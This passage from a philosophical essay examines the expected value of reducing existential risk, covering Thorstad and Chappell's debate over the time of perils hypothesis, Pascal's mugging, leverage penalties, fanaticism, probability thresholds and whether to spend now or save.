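f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v × (1 − q)/q.

The first term is the value gained during the dangerous period and cannot exceed the value of one century. The second is the value gained afterwards. When N is 1, the two add up to f × r × v/q, as in the worked example. The table applies the formula to a 1% cut in a risk of 20%.

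| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk per century | Value of the project | Credence at which it contributes as much as constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 1 in a million | 2,000v | 5 in a million |
| 1 century | 1 in 1,000 | 2v | 0.5% |
| 1 century | 1 in 100 | 0.2v | 5% |
| 10 centuries | 1 in a million | 270v | 1 in 27,000 |
| 50 centuries | 1 in a million | 0.05v | 18% |

We can therefore conclude little from a 1% credence that the risk will fall until we know how far and how soon. Thorstad makes a slip on this point when he says that a 10% cut is worth 160 centuries if a two-century period of danger gives way to a risk of 0.1%. His formula and table give 16. The risk would have to fall to 0.01% for the cut to be worth 160.

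The length of the dangerous period matters so much because people have to survive all of it. In the later version of his paper, *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One will be safe after the weekend and the other after a year. The first should try hard to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die within the year whatever she does today, so she is better off enjoying the time she has.

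A project can also fail to bring about a long future because it only postpones a catastrophe. If a treaty keeps a dangerous pathogen locked up until 2100 and someone releases it in 2101, the treaty has lowered this century's risk by raising the next century's. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to more complicated patterns of risk and to effects that last for different lengths of time. In the comments on Thorstad's essay, a sceptic of large estimates gave the extreme case of a project that delays extinction by one second. Chappell answered that other ways of averting extinction would delay it far longer, and that the high expected value comes from those. That seems right, but a project's chance of achieving one of them may be much smaller than its chance of helping people survive to the end of the century.

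### From "probably false" to a low expected value

Thorstad wrote in the abstract of the 2022 paper that the time of perils hypothesis "is probably false" and concluded that high estimates of existential risk may count against the overwhelming importance of reducing it. Chappell objected that a hypothesis can be probably false and still account for nearly all of an act's expected value, as it does in the worked example at a credence of 1 in 1,000. He calls the mistake the best model fallacy, which means choosing the model most likely to be true and calculating expected value from that model alone.

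In his later abstract, Thorstad drops the phrase and calls the hypothesis "a questionable empirical assumption". In both versions, he finds the arguments for it inconclusive. Chappell's point applies to this finding too, because inconclusive arguments might leave us with a credence of 5% or of one in a billion, and the model implies completely different actions in the two cases.

Thorstad replied that he had not overlooked how expected value works. He said that his academic readers already know that uncertainty matters, and that he leaves his own probability out of his papers because their arguments wouldn't justify a particular number. He calls the arguments inconclusive so that readers can decide for themselves how weak the arguments are.

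Chappell is right that it's a mistake to give up direct work because one reads that the hypothesis is probably false. But Thorstad is also right that we can't tell from a general point about expected value whether the credence is high enough to matter. Chappell accepts this. He says that his 1% was only an illustration for people who already roughly share his view of how plausible the hypothesis is, and that he wasn't trying to persuade anyone who thinks the probability is negligible.

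### Reasons to expect the risk to fall

People who think the risk is high now usually blame new technology. Thorstad points out that future technology will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. Anyone who expects the risk to fall needs to explain what will make people safer, and he examines three explanations.

Carl Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord describes humanity as a young agent that may acquire virtues such as patience and unity as it grows up. Thorstad finds this too vague to support a large fall in risk, and he tries to estimate what unity could achieve. A country with 5% of the world's people has reason to worry about its own citizens' deaths. If it came to care about everyone, it would care about twenty times as many people, so preventing extinction would become at most twenty times as important to it. That increase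 is far smaller than the fall in risk that the argument needs.

This estimate is weaker than it looks because it measures how much governments care, whereas the model depends on how much the risk falls. Governments that cared twenty times as much about a weapon might sign a treaty that removed nearly all the danger from it, or they might spend twenty times as much and achieve very little.

Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In Aschenbrenner's model, one part of the economy produces consumer goods, whose consumption raises the risk of extinction, and another produces safety, which lowers it. As people get richer, they gain less from each extra unit of consumption and have more to lose by dying, so they move workers and research into safety. If they allocate these resources optimally, and if consumption doesn't raise the risk much faster than safety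 lowers it, the risk eventually falls exponentially towards zero. A participant in the forum discussion of *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suspected, without having checked, that the result would survive if population growth were removed from the model. On that view, the result depends on the assumption that safety research lowers the risk exponentially and quickly enough.

Thorstad thinks this may be the best argument available, but he has two main objections to it. First, most people who worry about extinction think technology creates the danger, and technologies meant to make us safer can add to it. Deflecting asteroids is an example. Greaves and colleagues cite an estimate that a $20 billion deflection system could halve a one-in-a-million risk of extinction this century, and they calculate that it would save a life for every $400. But Thorstad reports that Ord and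 others think even researching such a system would be a bad idea, because somebody could use it to steer an asteroid *towards* the Earth. Second, nobody allocates the world's resources in the best way. Safety benefits every country, so each has a reason to leave the cost to the others.

The remaining explanation for a short dangerous period is that people will settle other planets. That would help with asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks at only about 1 in 10,000 for the next century, compared with a total risk of 1 in 6. A civilisation spread over many light years might have time to prepare for a disaster that began elsewhere, but spreading that far would take many millennia, so the dangerous period would still be long.

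These objections do more to weaken particular arguments than to show that the risk will stay high. In a footnote, Thorstad also sets aside the view that artificial intelligence could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single agent able to manage every other risk. He says the questions involved are too difficult to settle in a paper. His arguments therefore leave anyone who finds that view even slightly plausible with a reason to expect a fast and lasting fall in risk.

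### A conjunction of strong claims

In his December 2025 essay, Thorstad argues that the credence might be tiny. The versions of the time of perils hypothesis that give extinction prevention enormous value combine four claims:

- The risk is very high now, perhaps 10–20% this century.
- It will fall sharply within a few centuries.
- It will fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude.
- It will then stay low, without exception, for something like a million or a billion years.

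The largest estimates also assume that the population will grow enormously and that life will probably be good. Thorstad says it isn't obvious that these assumptions together deserve a probability near 1%, or even near 10^-5 or 10^-15. People can describe countless detailed, mutually exclusive futures, so most of them must be extremely unlikely. He thinks a claim about such a future should get a negligible probability by default, and that anyone who assigns a higher one should present evidence.

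One commenter on the essay offered an analogy for how a small credence in an extreme answer can distort an estimate. Suppose you ask seven-year-olds whether gravity weakens with the 2nd, the 20th or the 200th power of distance, where the 2nd is correct. If a child gives each wrong answer a credence of just over 3%, to be on the safe side, her probability-weighted average is about 9. Even a few percent is far too much for an extreme answer that has nothing in its favour.

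But depending on four claims doesn't by itself make a possibility's probability as low as 10^-15. If each claim had a 10% chance of being true given the ones before it, the probability of all four would be 1 in 10,000. If risk falls by five orders of magnitude straight after this century, the possibility needs a credence of only about 1 in 100,000 to contribute as much as constant risk, and 1 in 10,000 is ten times that. For the probability of all four to be 10^-15, each claim would need an average probability of about 1 in 5,600, even given the ones before it.

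That is hard to believe of all four claims. Many people who have studied the question accept the first, and it can be much weaker than Thorstad's version. If this century's risk is 0.1% and the later risk is one in a million, a 1% cut is still worth 10v. The last two also support each other, since anything powerful enough to lower the risk 100,000-fold, such as a permanent world institution, might well keep it low.

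We can also test the default by comparing it with the alternatives. One of Thorstad's readers pointed out that if we accept that the risk is high now, there are only a few broad possibilities. It may always have been high, but then our species would probably not have survived for 2,000 centuries. Or it may have risen recently, and will either stay high until we die out or fall again. These last two possibilities are both claims about the whole future, and neither seems natural enough compared with the other to get nearly all the probability. This is a good reason not to give a tiny credence to *some* eventual fall. It doesn't help much in deciding whether the fall will take one century or fifty, and the table shows how much depends on that.

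### Scenarios in which survival is bad

Thorstad's other objection is that anyone can invent scenarios with enormous stakes. He compares the argument to Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an infinite reward is supposed to give you a reason to believe in God. Critics of the wager reply that some other god might punish believers instead. Similarly, Thorstad proposes a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future has to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and a "time of Carol", in which a dictator named Carol tortures all living things for a very long time. We have to answer these by arguing about which scenarios are likely, not by inventing happier ones in return.

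Chappell replied that his exception already covers rival scenarios that cancel the benefit, and that the time of carols is far less credible than the time of perils. One commenter argued that the time of perils is more credible because people in every century will want themselves and their children to survive, which gives them a lasting motive to keep extinction risk low, while nobody has a comparable motive to bring about the time of carols.

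A rival scenario affects whether we should fund a project only if the project makes that scenario more or less likely. Most terrible futures need people in them, so a project that prevents extinction makes futures such as cruel dictatorships more likely, along with everything else that humanity might go on to do.

Suppose the long future has a 60% chance of being good and a 40% chance of being equally bad if the risk falls as in the worked example. The project's value then drops from 2,000v to about 400v. That still far exceeds 0.01v, and the credence needed for it to matter rises only to about 25 in a million. If a good future and a bad one are equally likely, the value disappears, and if a bad one is more likely, preventing extinction does harm in expectation.

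So the ordinary possibility that a long future will be bad is a more serious objection than the invented dictator. Greaves and colleagues acknowledge that someone who expects future lives to be bad overall might consider extinction the lesser evil. Others might reach a similar view because they give more weight to suffering than to happiness, or because they see no value in creating new people. Greaves and colleagues suggest that people with these views should turn to other direct work, such as making sure that powerful artificial agents have good values. That would change which projects the small credence supports, but not the rest of the argument.

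### Whether a long future requires implausibly low risk

A reader of Chappell's post argued that the charge of overconfidence can go in either direction. Someone who gives the time of perils hypothesis a credence of 10^-20 sounds wildly overconfident next to someone who gives it 10%. But if both are asked how likely humanity is to die out in the 50th century from now, if it gets that far, the person with the lower credence can give a moderate answer, such as 1 in 1,000. The person with the 10% credence now sounds overconfident, because they have to give a tiny probability. The chance of a very long future is the product of the chances of surviving each century in it, and that product can be 10% only if nearly all those chances are extremely close to 1.

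Chappell replied that the risk could be 1 in 1,000 in the 50th century and then fall by half every century. The reader answered that it would then be about 10^-18 by the 100th century, an estimate that again seems far too confident. After thinking it through, the reader withdrew the objection, because the risk only has to fall in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of centuries that have passed, rather than exponentially.

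Suppose the risk is 1/2 in the first century, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third, and so on. The chance of surviving the first N centuries is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ... × N/(N + 1), which equals 1/(N + 1). The expected number of centuries survived is therefore 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., which grows without limit. Yet the risk in the millionth century is still about one in a million, which is not an overconfident figure for a civilisation that has already lasted a million centuries.

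Laplace's law of succession produces the same fractions even if the world doesn't become safer. Someone who thinks the risk is constant, but has no idea how high it is, will treat each century of survival as evidence that it is low, and her estimate will fall as 1/N.

The reader was right about the mathematics, but the infinite sum grows so slowly that its being infinite makes little difference in practice. If the risk is 1/5 this century, 1/6 in the next, 1/7 in the one after, and so on, and we stop counting after a billion years, the expected future is about 58 centuries, compared with 4 if the risk stays at 20%. A 1% cut in this century's risk is then worth about 0.15v, which is fifteen times its value at constant risk but a tiny fraction of 2,000v.

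The result changes greatly if the risk falls a little faster. With risks of 1/5, 1/7, 1/9 and so on, the expected future is about 8,400 centuries, and the same cut is worth about 21v. The risk in the millionth century would be about 1 in 2 million, which again is not implausibly low. So two forecasts that start from the same risk, and that nobody could tell apart for a very long time, imply values for today's work that differ more than a hundredfold.

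This exchange weakens Thorstad's objection about conjunctions. A sudden fall of five orders of magnitude, with no exceptions afterwards, is only one way for the future to be long. A gradual decline can also make the expected future thousands of centuries long, and it requires no claim as bold as those on his list. The relevant credence therefore covers a whole family of futures, each weighted by how much the project would be worth in it. The stakes also vary across these futures. Gradual declines are easier to believe in than an abrupt fall, but they make the project worth much less than 2,000v.

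### Weighing a possibility without assuming it is true

Chappell argues that we should weigh a possibility by its stakes. This differs from acting as if the possibility were true, which the title of the forum essay *We should act as if we live at the hinge of history* recommends. Chappell sympathises with the essay's main point, that wrongly dismissing the hypothesis may be worse than wrongly accepting it, but he wouldn't act in every respect as if it were true. He notes that uncertainty might justify saving some money in case the hinge comes later.

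The two policies can recommend different things even when saving isn't an option. Take a smaller project that cuts this century's 20% risk by a billionth of its value, and let v be 10 billion lives. The project is worth 2 million lives if the risk will fall to one in a million after this century, but only 10 lives if the risk will stay at 20%. Someone with a credence of 1 in 1,000 in the first case should value the project at about 2,010 lives. If the same money would save 50,000 lives through near-term help, she should choose near-term help. If she acted as if the risk were going to fall, she would choose the project and give up about 48,000 lives in expectation.

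Weighing can also favour a mixture, because the first projects a fund pays for are usually better than the later ones. A fund's best idea for preventing a pandemic might beat near-term help even at a credence of 1 in 10,000, while its tenth-best idea might need a credence of 10%. This is the best way to understand MacAskill's concession that people with a credence of 0.1% might still put *significant* resources into direct work. It doesn't mean that they should spend as much on it as people with a credence of 30%.

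Chappell and Thorstad could both accept this arithmetic. At a credence of 1 in 1,000, the possibility of a short time of perils followed by very low risk accounts for most of the value of direct work, and at 10^-15 it makes no difference. They disagree about what credence to give a claim about the far future when the arguments for it are suggestive but untestable. Thorstad would start from a trivial probability and wait for evidence before raising it. Chappell thinks people can reasonably differ about what is implausible to begin with, and that it is itself a strong claim to say the risk will almost certainly never fall.

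Chappell's argument is stronger, because the risk could decline in several quite different ways, and a credence as low as 10^-15 requires near certainty that none of them will happen. But even a credence high enough to matter doesn't settle whether a particular project does more good than near-term help. That also depends on how much the project lowers the risk and how much likelier a long future is to be good than bad.

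## Whether very small probabilities of great influence should count

Chappell points out that a small credence can supply nearly all of an act's expected value. However low the probability, a large enough payoff seems to make up for it. The standard example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 blog post *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger asks you for five dollars. He claims that our world is a computer simulation, that he has powers from outside it, and that he will create and kill 3^^^^3 people unless you pay. The arrows are a notation for repeated exponentiation. Even the far smaller number 3^^^3 is a tower of threes more than seven trillion layers tall.

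You are almost certain that the stranger is lying. But on one common way of setting priors, a hypothesis loses half its probability for every extra bit of information it takes to state, so a claim that takes 20 more bits is about a million times less likely. An enormous number like 3^^^^3 takes very few bits to state. The stranger can therefore raise the number of lives he says are at stake much faster than he lowers the probability of his story. If you maximise expected value, you should pay him.

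The argument from stakes can look similar. Thorstad quotes a blogger, Bentham's Bulldog, who gives a 0.01% chance that an estimate of 10^52 happy future people is right. That makes the expected number 10^48, so lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10^20 would save 10^28 lives in expectation. People who think this conclusion comes too easily can object to the probabilities or to the rule for acting on them.

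### A penalty on having great influence

The economist Robin Hanson objected to the probability, suggesting that the prior probability of being able to affect many people should fall in inverse proportion to their number. This is called the leverage penalty, and it comes from a counting argument.

Suppose that nobody's fate depends on the decisions of more than ten people. In a population of P people, there are then at most 10 × P links between a person who decides and a person whose fate depends on the decision. Someone who decides the fate of N people has N of these links, so at most 10 × P/N people can have that much power. If you reason as if you were a random member of the population, your chance of being one of them is at most 10/N. With any fixed limit in place of ten, doubling N still halves this maximum chance, so the stranger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

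Yudkowsky examined the penalty in 2013 and found that it can require absurd amounts of evidence for ordinary discoveries. He imagines a physicist whose colleague has found simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. If the equations are true, our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex of people, which is 10 to the power of 10^100. We could prevent all those lives by destroying ourselves, so we would have influence over a googolplex of people. The penalty sets the prior odds against that at about a googolplex to one. Yudkowsky's very generous estimate is that everything a person could see and hear in a century would provide a Bayes factor of at most 10 to the power of 10^26, which is far too little to overcome those odds. The physicist must therefore reject the equations, however well they fit the data, because of what people might one day do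 with them.

The penalty is less of a problem for numbers that fit inside the known universe. Yudkowsky supposes that our descendants could live a total of 10^80 centuries, and that this depends on the roughly 100 billion humans who have lived so far. He puts the prior probability of being one of those early humans at about 10^-68. Any particular sequence of 226 coin tosses is about as improbable, yet you would believe it had happened if you watched it. In the same way, if only early humans have experiences like yours, what you see around you is enough to tell you that you are an early human.

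He adds that nearly all the improbability of having great influence comes from being an early human. Given that you are one, being among the 10,000 people who do most to save the galaxies is only about a 1 in 10 million coincidence. He also warns against accepting a prior of one in a million without question and then doubting all the evidence that could overcome it, since anyone who does this can never learn that they have influence.

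The penalty also changes how the stranger's evidence should affect your decision. Suppose he opens a fiery hole in the sky, which you thought was a billion times more likely if his story is true than if it is false. If your prior was 1/N, your credence rises to a billion/N, and with N lives at stake, the expected value of paying him is a billion lives. So you should pay him, and the amount you should pay doesn't depend on N. Yudkowsky thought it sensible to pay but was suspicious of the state of mind involved, because you hand over the money while almost certain that it will do nothing. He would rather conclude that his prior was wrong, even though a perfectly consistent reasoner would never have to do that.

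One of his readers pointed out that the stranger could threaten to torture a single person for an unimaginably long time, and a penalty based on the number of people would not apply. The natural fix is to count moments of experience instead of people. If the threat is real, almost every moment of experience falls during the torture, so you should be surprised to find yourself at the moment when someone can still prevent it.

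### When the size of the future cancels out

MacAskill's prior works like a leverage penalty on periods of history. If history lasts n centuries, the prior probability that our century is the most influential is 1/n. But the stakes may grow in proportion to n, because a longer history contains more people for the pivotal century to affect.

Suppose each century has 10 billion people. Suppose also that a project would raise the chance of securing the value of all n centuries by one in a million if ours is the pivotal century, and would achieve nothing otherwise. The table uses the Bayes factor of 100 from MacAskill's example.

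| Length of history in centuries | Prior | Credence after a factor of 100 | Lives gained if the time is pivotal | Expected lives gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 billion | 1 million |
| 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 trillion | 1 million |
| 100 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 quadrillion | 1 million |

As long as the Bayes factor B is much smaller than n, the credence is about B/n. If the stakes are k × n, the expected value is about B/n × k × n = k × B. Making history a million times longer therefore adds nothing to the project's expected value, while evidence ten times as strong makes it about ten times as large. If B can't exceed 100, as in MacAskill's example, the expected value can't exceed about 100 × k, however many people could fill the galaxy.

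Being unsure how long history will last doesn't change the expected value either. In the earlier case, history is equally likely to last 10 centuries or a million, so the prior is about 5%. Before we look at any evidence, the short history contributes 1/10 × 10 × k and the long one contributes 1/1,000,000 × 1,000,000 × k. Both equal k, so their average is also k. Mogensen's correction raises the credence a great deal but leaves the expected value unchanged, because the extra credence is all in histories where little is at stake.

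This is a good reply to anyone who argues from the size of the future alone. The blogger's calculation keeps the one part in 10^20 fixed while the number of people grows as large as he likes. He can't keep it fixed if the prior against having influence grows with that number.

### When the size of the future still matters

The cancellation requires a prior that falls as 1/n. Ord's law of succession instead gives a prior of 1 in 2,000 or 5% for a decisive event this century. Those figures depend on how much history has passed, and would be the same if the future were a billion times longer. If your credence that the time is pivotal is 1 in 1,000 in every row of the table, the expected gain is 1 million lives in the first row, 1 billion in the second and 1 trillion in the third.

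The same thing happens if you start with 1/n but have evidence whose Bayes factor grows with n, as in the argument about the first spaceflight, which gave a credence of 10% however long history is. So even if the conclusion depends entirely on the Bayes factor, the size of the future can still matter, because it can affect the Bayes factor. It then matters whether early centuries, or centuries with some other rare feature of ours, are especially likely to be pivotal.

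The cancellation also requires that the long future will happen, and as the first section explained, MacAskill's official hypothesis leaves out the cases in which it doesn't. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of dying out this century and would last n more centuries if it survived. A larger n doesn't make the 10% less plausible, so the value of preventing extinction grows with n.

A person who accepts self-sampling but rejects self-indication might restore the cancellation through the doomsday argument. In the earlier example, finding yourself among the first 100 billion people lowered your credence in a total of 200 trillion from 50% to about 0.1%. If the larger total were 200 quadrillion, your credence would fall to about one in a million. That future is a thousand times larger but also a thousand times less likely, so it adds about the same expected number of people. But MacAskill accepts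 self-indication, which undoes this reasoning. For him, the 1/n prior is a reason to doubt that we are the most influential people in a vast history, but a much weaker reason to doubt that we might prevent such a history from happening.

### Ignoring the smallest probabilities

The other objection is to the decision rule. Fanaticism is the view that a tiny probability of a large enough value outweighs any modest value that is certain. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) illustrates it with a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people you could have saved will die.

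A simple way to avoid this is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. Thorstad cites three proposed thresholds. The eighteenth-century mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet recommended ignoring probabilities of around 1 in 100,000, the French mathematician Émile Borel recommended 1 in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton recommends 5 × 10^-16, or 1 in 2 quadrillion.

Even MacAskill's lowest credence in the hinge of history hypothesis, 1 in 1,000, is well above all of these. But the chance that we live at a pivotal time is different from the chance that one person's act changes the outcome. You could be certain that this century will decide the whole future and still have almost no chance of affecting how it turns out.

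Greaves and MacAskill reply to the worry about fanaticism mainly at the level of society. They point out that cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. They suggest that $1 billion of well-chosen spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from artificial intelligence, which is ten times as high. If a donor who gives $10,000 has a proportional effect, her chance of averting the catastrophe is only one in ten billion. (In the passage on donors they write $10 billion where they had earlier written $1 billion, which would make it one in 100 billion.)

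They admit that few everyday decisions depend on probabilities that low. Their best example is wearing a seat belt on a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they concede that this may not be why people wear one. They are inclined to trust our intuitions about society and distrust those about very low probabilities.

The figure of 1 in 100,000 is too high to use here because it is only the chance of averting a catastrophe. For the act to have enormous value, a long future must also follow. The table assumes a credence of 1 in 1,000 that it would.

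| What has to happen | Probability | Ignored by Condorcet | Ignored by Borel | Ignored by Monton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion averts a catastrophe | 10^-5 | Borderline | No | No |
| $1 billion averts a catastrophe and a long future follows | 10^-8 | Yes | Yes | No |
| $10,000 averts a catastrophe | 10^-10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| $10,000 averts a catastrophe and a long future follows | 10^-13 | Yes | Yes | No |

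A large foundation that follows Borel can count the lives that its billion dollars would save this century, but has to ignore the long future. With 10 billion people in a century, a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving them is worth 100,000 lives, or one for every $10,000. If we treat pounds as dollars, that is a quarter as many lives per dollar as the best near-term charities save, on the estimate given earlier. The foundation can therefore accept every number in the argument from stakes and still choose near-term help.

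Thorstad argues that people who defend work on the long-run future repeatedly appeal to small probabilities. They rely on a small credence that the risk will fall, another that the population will grow enormously, and others for their views on decision theory or on the duties that compete with doing good. Each of these lowers the expected value, and even the most optimistic estimates can shrink by only so many orders of magnitude before the case fails. He allows that one such appeal might succeed, depending on the numbers, but doubts that a dozen could. The combined probability can also fall below even Monton's threshold. If the donor in the last row also depends on a 1 in 1,000 chance that the population will grow enough, her probability of having great influence drops to 10^-16.

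He sees a similar problem for the claim that we have a *duty* to put the long-run future first. Greaves and MacAskill argue that very high stakes override our smaller personal prerogatives, such as spending on ourselves. For the duty to hold, direct work has to be much better than the alternatives. If small credences have already removed most of its estimated advantage, an argument may still show that direct work is better, but not by enough to establish the duty.

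Thorstad is right about the multiplication, as long as each probability takes the earlier ones into account. But his list mixes two kinds of uncertainty. The population has to grow for the donor's money to do enormous good, so the chance of growth belongs in the probability that she compares with the threshold. Her credence in fanaticism does not belong there, because having only a 10% credence that she should count tiny probabilities does not make her donation any less likely to prevent a catastrophe. She needs a separate rule for acting when she is unsure which decision theory is correct.

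Another problem with thresholds is that the result depends on how people divide up their acts. Suppose 100,000 donors each have $10,000 to give. If they all follow Borel, each ignores her one in ten billion chance and gives nothing to direct work. But a single donor with the same billion dollars has a 1 in 100,000 chance, which Borel's rule lets her count. She too would have to ignore it if she gave the money away in 100,000 instalments and judged them one at a time. A similar problem arises for outcomes. The chance of a catastrophe on a particular day in a particular city may be below the threshold, even when the chance of one somewhere this century is well above it. Anyone who uses a threshold therefore needs a principled way to group acts and outcomes, and the choice of grouping may matter more than the threshold.

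### What it costs to reject fanaticism

Philosophers defend fanaticism mainly by trying to show that every alternative is worse. Greaves and MacAskill describe one such argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. A 99% chance of saving ten thousand lives seems better than saving a thousand for certain. Lowering the probability by another 1% of its current value and making the benefit ten times larger seems to be a further improvement. After about 2,750 such steps, the chance of success is below one in a trillion and the possible benefit is immense. If each gamble is better than the one before it, and "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than saving a thousand people for certain.

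To avoid this conclusion, you have to give up transitivity or say that at least one of the steps is not an improvement. With Borel's threshold, the step that fails is roughly step 1,375, where the chance of winning first drops below one in a million. No increase in the prize, however large, then makes up for a 1% reduction in a chance that was already tiny. Beckstead and Thomas call such theories timid. They argue that timid theories lead to extreme risk aversion in some cases, and can make the right choice depend on things that nobody's choice affects, such as how many happy people live in a distant galaxy. A theory that puts an upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be is also timid, because near the limit, saving more lives adds almost no value.

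Hayden Wilkinson's argument uses a principle about reflection. Suppose you know that you would prefer the gamble to the safe option whatever you learned about some remote matter, such as how well people lived in ancient India. It seems you should then prefer the gamble now, without doing the research. Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism must sometimes prefer the safe option anyway.

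In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) finds neither argument persuasive. Beckstead and Thomas rely on separability, the principle that we can compare two options without considering the parts of the world that neither changes. Russell argues that fanaticism is inconsistent with the general forms of both this principle and Wilkinson's principle about reflection. A fanatic therefore can't criticise her opponents for violating them, because she violates them too. More restricted versions of both principles do support fanaticism if we add stronger assumptions, but someone who finds the general principles plausible has as much reason to reject fanaticism as to accept it. Russell concludes that "All of the consistent views that emerge are very strange."

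Accepting fanaticism also has obvious problems. The fanatic has to pay the mugger unless she has some other reason to give his story almost no credence, and the sums that define her expected values may not converge. This happens if possible prizes grow faster than their probabilities shrink, because each new possibility then adds more to the total than the last.

For this reason, some people prefer to return to adjusting the probability. The forum essay *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* argues that, given results like Beckstead and Thomas's, the most promising justification for refusing a mugger is extreme confidence that he is lying or mistaken, although penalising large values in our priors won't rule out every long shot. Chappell also gives muggers' claims a vanishingly low credence, but he thinks claims about the long-run future are far more credible, even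 though they are speculative. He can therefore reject the mugger and accept the argument from stakes, but only because he has judged the two stories separately. Someone who finds a long, safe future nearly as fanciful as the mugger's story can reject the case for direct work in the same way.

A more modest way to change the probability is to allow for mistakes in estimating it. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, considers what Pascal should plan to do if he expects to misjudge how likely muggers are to be honest. Suppose the true probability is 10^-15, and Pascal is equally likely to estimate it as 10^-16, 10^-15 or 10^-14. He is as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high, but his average estimate is 3.7 times too high, because the overestimate adds more than the underestimate subtracts. People who estimate a project's chance of preventing extinction are probably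 in a similar position, and should expect their errors to inflate its expected value.

The correction can also go the other way. In another of Russell's examples, half of all muggers have a 10^-16 chance of being honest and half have a 10^-20 chance, and Pascal can't tell them apart. If he judges that a mugger is one of the more honest ones, an offer that seems to be worth 1.5 times the price is really worth only 0.75 times the price. If he judges that the mugger is one of the less honest ones, an offer that seems to be worth 1.5 times the price is really worth about 7,500 times the price, because he has probably been too suspicious. Allowing for error is good practice when comparing real projects, but it doesn't get rid of fanaticism, because a sufficiently generous offer is still worth taking however large the expected errors are.

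Every way to keep very small probabilities of great influence from dominating our decisions has significant drawbacks. Ignoring probabilities below a threshold seems the least attractive, because the results depend so heavily on how we group acts and outcomes. Assigning a low prior to great influence is better in that people can argue about the prior with evidence. A low prior is easier to defend when the claim of great influence rests on a stranger's made-up number than when it rests on a forecast that humanity might survive a dangerous century and then last a long time.

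### Credences that are ranges

Every credence so far has been a single number, but some philosophers think a rational person's credence should be a range when the evidence is this poor. On the usual version of this view, one act is better than another only if it has the higher expected value for every probability in the range. If each act has the higher expected value for some of those probabilities, neither is better, and they are not equally good either.

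The small project from the previous section is worth 2 million lives if the risk of extinction will soon fall to one in a million and 10 lives if it won't. The same money would save 50,000 lives through near-term help, so the project is better if the credence that the risk will fall is above about 2.5%. If the credence is instead a range from 0.1% to 10%, the project is worth anywhere from about 2,000 to 200,000 lives, and the two options are unranked. Raising the value of near-term help to 51,000 lives would make it the better option if the two had been equally good, but it doesn't make it better when they are unranked. On this view, even someone who counts every probability, however tiny, may be unable to conclude from a small chance of great good that direct work is better.

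Chappell replies to a related argument, that the effects of our acts become too unpredictable for us to have any idea how they change the far future. He says we should give some credence to this view and some to the view that things like good government and education are more likely to help than harm in the long run. The first view gives no reason for or against promoting such things, so even a little credence in the second should decide the matter.

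A commenter answered that this works only if being clueless means having a precise expected value of zero. Suppose you are split evenly between the two views, and that on the hopeful view an act is worth 10. If the other view puts the act's value at exactly 0, the average is 5 and you should do it. But if it gives a range from −100 to 100, the average runs from −45 to 55, so you can't say the act is better than doing nothing. The hopeful view would need a weight of more than 10/11, or about 91%, to bring the whole range above zero.

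The answer's arithmetic is correct, so a defender of direct work has to argue that the range is narrower than that, as Greaves and MacAskill do. They describe a very pessimistic set of assumptions, with only 10^14 expected future people, a 0.001% chance of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence, and $1 billion of spending that removes 0.001% of that risk. Spending on safety would then save 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than bed nets do. They don't think any reasonable range of probabilities extends that far, but they are more confident that these assumptions would be unreasonable as a single best estimate.

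Their confidence is hard to share when the credences are about the far future. Chappell and Thorstad mention figures for the time of perils that run from 1% down to 10^-15. Someone who thinks such thin evidence calls for a range of credences would have trouble justifying one that lies entirely above the point below which near-term help is the better choice.

But leaving the options unranked doesn't favour near-term help. Saving a child from malaria also affects the long-run future, through population, economic growth and politics, and we don't know precisely how large those effects are or whether they are good. If they count, the value of near-term help is also a range, possibly a very wide one. A donor with imprecise credences may therefore be free to choose either option. The argument from stakes then permits her to choose direct work, though she might have expected it to require this.

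## Whether to act now or save for a later time

Large stakes can make direct work better than near-term help, even if the present is probably not pivotal. They don't give direct work the same advantage over saving, because saving also aims to affect the long-run future. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the present is pivotal and a 5% chance that the time fifty years from now will be, and that a million dollars spent at a pivotal time does an amount of good X. Spending the money now is worth 0.01X in expectation, while saving it for fifty years is worth 0.05X, even if it earns no interest. If X turns out to be a billion times larger than we thought, direct work looks far better than near-term help, but saving is still five times as good as direct work.

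A low credence therefore matters more here than in the comparison with near-term help. Saving also has an initial advantage because money grows. MacAskill calculates that a fund earning 5% a year after inflation would be 17,000 times as large after 200 years. Even if it grew only one percentage point faster than the world economy, its share of the economy would be seven times as large by then. If civilisation might last for billions of years, waiting two centuries gives up only a tiny part of the future that the money could affect.

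### Missed chances and false alarms

Chappell sympathised with an argument that compares two mistakes, wrongly dismissing the hinge of history hypothesis and wrongly accepting it. If we save when there will never be a better time to act, we miss a chance that won't come back, and humanity may die out before anyone spends the money. If we treat an ordinary time as pivotal, we waste some money, but people will have many years, perhaps millions, to save for the pivotal time. The first mistake is worse, so a credence well below 50% can justify acting now, just as people insure houses that probably won't burn down.

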